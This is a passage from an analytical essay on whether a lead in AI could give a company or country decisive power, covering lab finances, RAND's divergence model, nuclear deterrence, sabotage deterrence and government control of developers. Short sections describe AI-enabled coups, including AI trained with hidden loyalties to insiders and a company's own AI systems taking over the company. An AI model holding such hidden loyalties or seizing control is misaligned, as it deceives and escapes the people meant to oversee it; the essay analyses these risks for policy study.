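| Revenue | $16.3 billion (first half of 2026) | $13.1 billion (2025) |
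| Operating costs | About $17 billion (first half of 2026) | $34 billion (2025) |
| Large recent fundraising | $81.3 billion (November 2026) | $122 billion (March 2026) |
| Valuation at the time | $1.5 trillion | $852 billion |

These figures cover different periods, so they don't show which company earned more in 2026. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes it had issued.

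Much of the leaders' money goes to their rivals. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus 1 data centre, according to Your AI Reference. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains that SpaceX's AI division, xAI, couldn't use the site. The chips went to the company that had customers for them, as we would expect from the revenue loop, but SpaceX, a weaker competitor in AI, gets $15 billion a year in return.

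Google can keep competing without having the best model, because its other businesses can pay for chips. Rapid growth in customers can slow a leader's research for a while, because serving customers and doing research use the same chips. The essay describes frequent outages at Anthropic in spring 2026 and at least three occasions when attempts to free up computing power accidentally made its coding tool worse.

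### Data and staff

There is less evidence for the data loop. A developer can study where its AI fails and which answers users accept, then train on what it learns. But nobody has published a good estimate of how much this improves the next model. Google has vast amounts of data from Search, YouTube and Gmail, but according to the essay it was still well behind OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2026.

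The customers who pay the most may contribute the least data. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to InterCapital, and many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their information. Mozilla lists "zero data retention" among the features that typically come with closed models. Developers of open-weight models may get even less usage data, because people can run those models on their own machines without sending anything back.

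Success also helps a company recruit. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* partly credits this for the strength of OpenAI and Anthropic, and contrasts them with xAI, which kept losing key staff, and Meta, whose leadership kept changing. But departures can also weaken a leading company. Anthropic, which had 5,300 employees in September 2026, warned in its prospectus that people might leave if they came to feel it wasn't living up to its values. Automated research would make the recruiting advantage matter less, since a company could then add researchers by buying chips.

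### Changes of leader and cheap rivals

OpenAI led mostly unchallenged for three years after it released ChatGPT, which brought it money, users and prestige, but Anthropic still overtook it in coding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic then struggled relative to OpenAI, and that its revenue grew "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026. He blames a period of weaker Anthropic models, several of which users disliked, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

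Because customers are willing to switch, a better model brings in revenue within months, but a company that falls behind can lose its advantage just as fast. In spring 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep overtaking each other and that everyone else would find it very hard to catch up, but Google had caught up by late October.

Anthropic doesn't seem to expect its sales to keep it ahead either. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

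Cheap open-weight models also limit what a leader can charge. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 one open model was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, at 30% of the price. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about 60-fold in 45 months. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, handles only part of the market, but in August eight of its ten most-used models were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

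Cloutier and colleagues warn that the leading companies' margins would collapse if open models stayed good enough at a fraction of the cost. That hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the cost of paying employees in stock, went from -13% in the first quarter of 2026 to 19% in the second and 11% in the third. The third-quarter fall may have been due more to OpenAI than to open models.

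Customers still pay extra for the best model. Cloutier and colleagues use Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher in their tests. On a test of professional tasks, Fable was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, which means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. That lead is enough to support a higher price while it lasts. But once an open model can do the same work, the leader can't charge much for that work, so the leader's revenue depends on staying ahead of open models.

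### RAND's model

A country's lead might grow in ways that a company's doesn't, especially once AI can do most work. Tobias Sytsma's report for RAND, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do any job a person can. There are three gaps between them:

- The technology gap, Δx, measures how much more the leader produces with the same amount of labour and capital because its technology is better.
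- The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more labour per person the leader has, counting both people and AI systems at work.
- The hardware gap, Δh, measures how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of zero means that the two economies are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The gaps change according to three equations:

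yearly change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + βΔz

yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz - τ(Δz - Δh)

yearly change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

In the first equation, φ is the leader's head start in technology, and β is how much it learns from using AI. If λx is negative, technology spreads to the follower and the gap tends to close. If λx is -0.14, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λx is positive, there is an intelligence explosion, and the gap grows faster the larger it gets.

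In the second equation, ξ is a head start in deployment, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The follower's own adoption of AI makes λz negative. The term with τ slows the leader down, and applies only when Δz is larger than Δh, meaning that the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. In that case Δh also replaces Δz in the first equation, because the leader can't learn from AI it has no hardware to run.

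In the third equation, ψ is a head start in hardware, μ is how strongly higher income leads to more investment in hardware, and λh is negative because the follower builds hardware too. All three head starts last between three months and two years and then fade. The income gap, Δy, equals Δx + Δz if hardware is ample and investment in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, responds quickly. Slower investment delays the income gap, but if hardware is ample, it doesn't change whether the lead eventually grows.

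The data loop in this model is β, and the revenue loop is μ. Talent has no term of its own.

### When a lead widens by itself

Suppose that hardware is ample, the head starts have faded and there is no intelligence explosion, so λx and λz are both negative. The technology gap grows only if the leader learns from using AI faster than its technology spreads, which means that βΔz has to be larger than -λxΔx. The deployment gap grows only if ρΔx is larger than -λzΔz. Both gaps can grow together only if

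β × ρ > λx × λz

Sytsma gives example values for several possible futures. In the "development flywheel", technology spreads quickly, but use and improvement strongly reinforce each other. This reinforcement is very weak in the "scaling wall".

| Case | β | ρ | λx | λz | β × ρ | λx × λz | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.9 | 0.9 | -0.2 | -0.2 | 0.81 | 0.04 | The lead widens |
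| Scaling wall | 0.05 | 0.1 | -0.25 | -0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | The lead shrinks |

If the two gaps in the flywheel case are equal, each grows by 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7 times its own size per year, so it doubles in about a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the ratio it represents, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold after a year and sixteenfold after two. In the scaling-wall case, the gaps eventually halve about every four years.

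A flywheel this fast would soon run short of hardware, and the revenue loop would then matter more. If ordinary investment responds quickly, the lead still widens as long as

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The flywheel case has a μ of 0.1 and a λh of -0.2, so it also passes this test (0.09 against 0.02). But the gaps now take about four and a half years to double.

Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of output a year. The AI industry currently spends about 1% of world output, so today's revenue loop is probably nearer the weak end of that range.

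### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran thousands of 20-year simulations of the model, choosing the parameters at random from wide ranges. The leader and follower converged in about 20% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

The length of the head start had almost no effect on how many runs converged, but it affected how unequal the runs that didn't converge became. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 62% with a two-year head start.

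Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an explosion term, meaning a positive λx. They took about ten years on average. Another 80 runs reached that gap because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two because of the flywheel alone. Deployment usually outgrew the available hardware before the flywheel could widen the gap that much.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to build more capacity. With American export controls, the leader restricts a follower instead. A strong version of full-stack denial prevented a 100-fold gap in 11.5% of the explosion cases and 92.8% of the others. A strong version of "ecosystem containment", which limits how widely other countries use the leader's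 AI, prevented it in only 0.8% and 19.3% of those cases, respectively.

Acting sooner helped most in the explosion cases, where strong denial averted about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early enough. But Sytsma assumed that denial would change the parameters by fixed amounts. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might not be able to enforce denial unless it controlled something the leader couldn't replace. The figure of 92.8% also comes from only about 80 runs.

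### Why these shares are not probabilities

The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, and Sytsma warns against reading them as forecasts. The range for λx matters most. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from -0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of runs had an intelligence explosion from the start. In this model a positive λx always makes the lead widen, so all the convergent runs came from the other 38%, more than half of which converged.

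The same adjustment changes what the 96% figure means. If the runs divided as the range implies, nearly 80% of those with an explosion term reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those without one. In the runs where the gap widened but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. So the model gives fairly little reason to expect extreme dominance within 20 years if there is no explosion.

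The upper limit for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's work on automated research and assumed that AI software would improve four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for technology in general, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the advantage after rivals copied it. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how much of the advantage a leader could keep.

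The model also makes a mathematical error. The calculation gives a fixed amount by which the technology gap would grow each year, but the model multiplies that amount by the size of the gap. The two agree only when Δx is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. The model makes the explosion too weak for smaller gaps and increasingly too strong for larger ones.

At the other end of the range, even Sytsma's fastest rate of spread may be too slow. With a λx of -0.30, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve, whereas AI developers have recently matched each other's models within months. If the gap halved every six months, λx would be about -1.4. If β and ρ are both 0.5, their product is 0.25. With the flywheel's λz of -0.2, that product is above the threshold of 0.06 at Sytsma's rate, so the lead would widen, but below the threshold of 0.28 at the faster rate, so the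 lead would shrink. The right value is probably somewhere in between, because a whole economy's technology includes factories and ways of working, which spread more slowly than AI models.

Sytsma had no data to estimate β or ρ and let both vary from 0 to 1. The model also keeps every parameter constant however large the gap becomes. If followers copied more intensively as they fell further behind, fewer leads would widen, and those that did might stop widening once the gap was large.

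The model leaves out alliances and war. Weaker countries could pool their chips and markets against the leader, or side with the leader and leave the remaining countries even further behind. A follower that expected its income to fall to a hundredth of the leader's might attack while it still could. Its reason to attack would be strongest during an intelligence explosion, when economic denial would probably fail.

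## How an AI lead becomes military, economic and political power

A lead in AI becomes power over other countries only in stages. Somebody has to turn the AI's ideas into working designs, build them in quantity, train people or machines to use them, and then decide to use them against a rival that can hit back. Better AI speeds up the design stage most. The later stages depend more on factories, organisations and politics, and in a fast takeoff they could easily take longer than the lead lasts.

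### From a model to a weapon

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with brilliant ideas for making drone swarms fight well. A country would still have to set up factories, which takes thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and information. The armed forces would then face thousands more decisions before they could use the drones in battle. A rival a few months behind could also match the leader's AI long before the leader finished a new factory.

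AI could also make weapons cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because much of that cost is office work. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration, legal work and business development make up another 21% or 22%.

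If AI did all of that for free, 31% to 51% of the costs would remain, so rockets would become two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching them by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks many components could get cheaper. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the cost of welding, materials and physical tests will be harder to cut without robots.

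Cyberattacks are probably the quickest way to turn better AI into military strength, because they don't need a factory. Fearon thinks a country would gain a lot, at least briefly, if its AI could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems. If both sides had such AI, neither could be sure its own weapons would work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

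Fearon expects better targeting to help defenders on land, because attacking troops expose themselves when they cross open ground. He accepts that the first country to use AI well might seize or hold some territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but he doesn't think it could conquer a nuclear-armed country.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk. A country far behind in AI can still compete in a nuclear crisis by accepting more risk. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that if deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world, and if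 it fails, countries will take great risks to restore it.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think that even with much better AI, it would remain very hard to take away a rival's second strike (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, they described three ways to do it in 2026: destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, stop its leaders from ordering a launch, or shoot down the missiles.

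Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the water distorts it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining sonar, magnetic sensors, satellite images of their wakes and patrols by underwater drones. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The United States tracked Soviet submarines well for parts of the Cold War, partly because they had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean, but never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

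Mobile missiles, which Russia and China carry on large trucks, look easier for AI to find. Satellites and intercepted signals already produce more data than human analysts can read, and China's parades provide pictures of its launchers for training an AI to recognise them. The attacker also wouldn't need exact positions if AI could narrow the search to an area small enough to bombard with nuclear weapons. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and launchers that drive faster.

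AI might threaten nuclear command networks most by helping an attacker hack them, though Winter-Levy is very uncertain how vulnerable they are. Even a short delay in the order to retaliate could give the attacker time to hit more submarines and launchers. But the attacker couldn't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and discovery might look like the start of a war. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Even destroying the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically.

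Missile defence has to find, track and hit perhaps hundreds of missiles within half an hour, and decoys cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. A country whose missiles could no longer get through could still deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the attacker's cities.

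### Why destroying 95% is not enough

Winter-Levy says that if an attack destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons, the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Destroying 95% would only halve the number of surviving weapons. An arsenal of 300 warheads would have 15 left, and one submarine can carry as many as 200.

It is also much harder to destroy every weapon than to destroy any particular one. Suppose an attacker has to hit 100 weapons and has the same, independent chance of destroying each:

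| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In reality the chances would not be independent, because a new sensor might work on every submarine or on none. That would make complete success more likely than in the table. But an attacker relying on one method would also risk complete failure, and it couldn't rehearse the attack to find out whether the method worked.

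Some people think a partly successful strike could still be useful. US policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI cut the expected damage that much, American threats might become more believable, and a rival might give way without a war. Better AI can't settle how much damage a government would accept, because that is a political question.

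### What a much larger lead could change

Most of these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than threatened countries can adapt. That might happen in a fast takeoff, and the leader could then have a period in which it could strike successfully. Rivals would see a country filling the oceans with sensors or building a huge missile shield, but they might not notice if it suddenly became much better at analyzing the intelligence it already had, in which case they wouldn't know they needed to move their launchers.

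Pimpale makes the most detailed case that a large lead could defeat deterrence. Satellites would use radar to look for submarines' wakes and lasers to look for submarines as much as 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow any they found. The leader would put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate missiles would let it use smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo on nuclear war.

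The argument depends on the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses the spending race. The advantage would reverse if the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The leader might still win by outspending its rival, though decoys would make this more expensive.

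Projects this large would also take years and be visible from the start, so the leader would need to stay ahead for that long. A short lead is more dangerous if the leader can use software and existing sensors and weapons, but relying on these leaves it fewer ways to deal with submarines it can't find.

Some people expect superintelligence to invent something nobody has thought of. Fearon grants that an AI able to control generals' minds would defeat any deterrent, but he doubts that policy can start by assuming AI can do anything physics allows. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure about going that far, but expects organisations to be a more durable limit. A president who hears that an AI has found every Chinese weapon may not believe it, and the armed forces would have to carry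 out thousands of steps without error. Such doubts make a deliberate first strike unlikely even in a fast takeoff, but they are less reassuring if a leader thinks the other side is about to strike.

### Economic strength and control of access

A country with better AI could become richer and use the money to arm itself, support allies or reward governments that cooperate. In the extreme case, it could outgrow every other country. That growth would depend on its companies putting the AI to work, which takes longer than training it. New factories and data centres need land, machines and electricity, and even if an AI could design a power station in a day, building the station would take much longer. Regulation can add years too. A government could change its rules to speed things up, but it would still have to wait for construction.

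Wealth also gives a country only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but they haven't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says attempts to coerce nuclear powers with sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a very mixed record. An economic lead would probably give a country more influence over states without nuclear weapons, or over matters its rivals don't consider vital.

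A leader could also gain influence by deciding who may use its best models. A customer that loses access can switch to the best available substitute, so a threat to cut off access is only as strong as the gap between the leader's model and that substitute. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind, and several American companies sold models of similar quality. A government would have to control all of these companies to make the threat work, and even then the customer would lose only some months of progress, though those months would matter far more in a fast takeoff.

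The threat to take away access works best against countries that depend on the models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it has little access there to take away. Other countries may also control something the leader needs, such as chipmaking machines or essential materials.

AI might also bring political power through persuasion. Fearon thinks an AI that could persuade large majorities of any opinion its owner chose would be almost impossible to resist, but he considers such an AI fanciful. He expects better propaganda mostly to make people more divided and less trusting. That could weaken a rival without giving the leader control over it.

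### Why the American nuclear monopoly did not bring world control

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949. Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. They also didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States only limited power over the Soviet Union. The United States had only a handful of bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had a large army in central Europe. The Soviet Union had already endured heavy losses in the war and might not have surrendered to save a few cities. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin despite the monopoly, and the United States responded by flying in supplies. To control the world, the Americans would have had to destroy Soviet power, occupy or supervise a vast country, and then stop everyone else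 from building a bomb.

This history is good evidence that a government may leave a great advantage unused, but it is weaker evidence of what a leader in AI would do. As Bostrom argued, a leader able to disarm its rivals with few deaths would have less reason to hold back. The leader might also be more afraid of losing its advantage if it expected a rival to catch up within months.

### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

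On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found them while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

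Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to new encryption. One cryptography researcher found such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). US agencies said the discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat. British and Australian agencies also called for a faster switch (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

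A private company can therefore gain knowledge of possible military value before the public has seen the model that produced it. A government that could secretly read its rivals' messages would learn a lot about their plans without building any weapons. The US government heard about the weaknesses before other countries did because the companies reported to it, which is an advantage of having the leading developers at home.

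But there is no public evidence that the United States used the weaknesses against anyone, or that they are practical enough to use. After the public warning, every other government knew to change its encryption, which made the weaknesses less valuable for spying. Rival developers also learned from the warning that such weaknesses exist, much as they learned from OpenAI's launch of o1 that reasoning models worked. It isn't public whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weaknesses. If they did, neither company was the only one to know about them for long, and others may find them too.

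The response also gives some idea of how long defence takes. Replacement standards already exist, based on different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI know what is wrong and have strong reasons to hurry, but they expect to finish changing their own systems only in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones done sooner. Organisations with less money and expertise will probably take longer. If AI were progressing ten times as fast, a six-month repair would span five years of progress at today's pace, and an attacker might find the next weakness before defenders had fixed the last.

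### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

A country that expects to lose its deterrent, or its independence, has a reason to stop the leader early. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted that states would do this by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, no power would dare to bid openly for dominance, because its rivals would wreck the attempt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later defended the idea against critics.

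The attacks could start with hacking that spoils a training run. If that failed, a state might secretly damage power lines or data centres, then fire missiles at them, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly. MIRI doubts that a delay would deter a state hoping for permanent dominance.

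A delay can still prevent dominance if it is longer than the leader's lead. Delaying American projects by six months could remove most or all of the American lead over China, but it would have much less effect if the United States delayed China's projects by the same amount.

#### Detection

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thinks the resulting intelligence explosion would take months and that rivals could see it. MIRI replies that models get better at AI research gradually, as they improve at programming and other general skills, so a developer could approach the line in small steps. Inspections would make this gradual approach easier to see, but a state might have to threaten sabotage before a rival allowed them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation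 is harder than supporters of deterrence admit.

A vague red line may still deter. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it is more careful than it would be if no NATO country ever did so. Spies would have years to study the leader in a slow takeoff, although each small step would be easier to excuse, while in a fast takeoff they might learn of the leader's progress too late. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR's review of the company was months behind events.

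#### Timing

Sabotage has to come before the leader's AI is good enough to protect itself or help the leader retaliate. A state that waits for proof may wait too long, while one that acts early may attack a project that would never have given anyone dominance. Delaney thinks MAIM best fits a takeoff lasting months to years. If takeoff is much faster, China may be taken by surprise, and if it is much slower, China may see no need to attack because it expects to catch up. Even a takeoff of several months would give a government little time to notice the danger, agree on what it meant and prepare an attack.

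#### Escalation

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a balance based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. Better security could take away both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and a missile strike on a data centre could lead to nuclear war.

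Slow and fast takeoffs could each increase this danger in some ways and reduce it in others. A slow takeoff gives governments time to begin with small attacks and negotiate, but it also gives the leader time to move its computers underground or spread them over many sites. In a fast takeoff the computers would be more exposed, but a frightened rival might start with a large attack because it had time for only one attempt.

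Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney puts the chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States will then back down at 60%. These estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict, and about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down.

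## Company, state or coalition: who would hold the advantage

The first AI able to automate AI research will probably belong to a company, since companies built nearly all of today's leading models. But the company may not keep control of it. Its government could take over the project, allied governments could demand a share, or a few people inside the company or the government could keep the AI for themselves.

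### A single company

MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely of the three to end up ruling, because its government could take it over by force. Davidson also thinks a company is unlikely to rule, but in an appendix to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* he works out how one might outgrow everyone else, and finds that scenario surprisingly plausible.

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get for a while by automating its research before anyone else. It could then extend the monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, because its superior AI would attract investors and its better software would get more out of each chip. It might also sabotage its rivals or lobby for rules that hurt them. As long as the monopoly lasted, the company would control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

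To produce more than half of world output, it would also need more factories, machines and robots than everyone else combined, and it would have to get them before a rival automated its own research. Davidson values the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, which is far too much to buy. The company would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion worth and nobody else's stock grows:

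| Time for the company's stock to double | Stock after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

In Davidson's example, the company has nine months, so its stock would have to double about once a month. He had estimated that it would double about once a year just after AGI. He later decided that the company would have much better AI by the end of a software explosion. That makes faster doubling more plausible, but the stock would still have to double about 12 times as fast as he had estimated.

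Kokotajlo thinks the company's chances are better. He imagines it selling profitable products to the rest of the world and using the money to buy raw materials and human labour to build its own robot economy. Once that economy is bigger than everyone else's combined, the company no longer needs the money. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build working "nanobots" in under three months between 5% and 50%. Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

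A company's one advantage over a country is that it can more easily refuse sales that would teach its rivals too much. But it would be hard to hide so many new factories, and the government would have strong security reasons to intervene, because factories can make weapons. The company in Davidson's scenario would have to hold the government off through lobbying, lawsuits and the government's dependence on its services.

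### Small groups that capture large ones

A company that could capture its government wouldn't have to outgrow or fight it, and Kokotajlo expects a company to win this way. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he adds that he usually imagines the company's own AI systems taking over the company first. The AI systems would then hold the advantage, even if the company and the government still seemed to be in charge.

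*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize power. Anyone trying to seize power today needs many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their jobs removes this obstacle. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey only him. Company insiders could secretly make AI loyal to themselves before supplying it to the government or the army, and that AI might pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, persuasion and hacking.

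If a company built the AI that runs a state's forces, that AI might secretly obey the company's insiders instead of the state. Such secret loyalties are the most direct challenge to the usual view that a company can't beat a state, because that view assumes the state's forces obey the state.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, check models for hidden loyalties and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. A government project would need such safeguards too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes detailed plans for dealing with internal power grabs, stolen models and outside military threats.

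### How far the US government controls its developers

Until recently the US government mostly left AI companies alone. Within hours of returning to office in 2025, President Trump cancelled an order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*).

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for testing the most capable models (*Executive Order 14409*, Federal Register, 2026). Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The head of the NSA would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

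Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

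The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the ban was necessary. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said this made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions other possible causes, including that Anthropic may have shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, or that the ban may have been part of an older dispute over limits Anthropic wanted on the Pentagon's use of its AI.

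The government lifted the ban on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but only American organisations approved by the government could use Mythos 5, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI had also agreed to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers temporarily. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

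So the US government can take a leading model off the market within hours, even when its legal authority is uncertain. Rozenshtein explains that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software running on American servers. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it's also unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, which would give them constitutional protection. A court might eventually have sided with Anthropic, but the ban ended after 18 days. In a fast takeoff, a ruling against the government could come too late to matter.

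A government can still block a model much more easily than it can control what a company does with it. The June order didn't forbid Anthropic's American employees to use Mythos for research, although losing its foreign researchers would have slowed the company down. The 30 days of government access depend on a planned release, so they might never begin for a model that a company kept for its own use. The government also learned about Fable's weakness because outsiders had tested it, which they can't do with a model they have no access to.

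### China's government and its developers

China's government has broader formal powers. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist the intelligence services, and since 2023 developers have needed official approval to offer chatbots to the Chinese public. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. An AI company would have little hope of overturning such a decision in court.

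But the Chinese government has let the country's leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and it can't recall a model that people around the world have downloaded. The US government could shut off Fable 5 because the model ran only on servers Anthropic controlled. If a Chinese company took the lead, the Chinese government would probably tell it to stop publishing, and could then take control of the company's next model. A Chinese company would therefore be even less likely than an American one to hold a decisive advantage against its government's wishes.

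### What chip suppliers could demand

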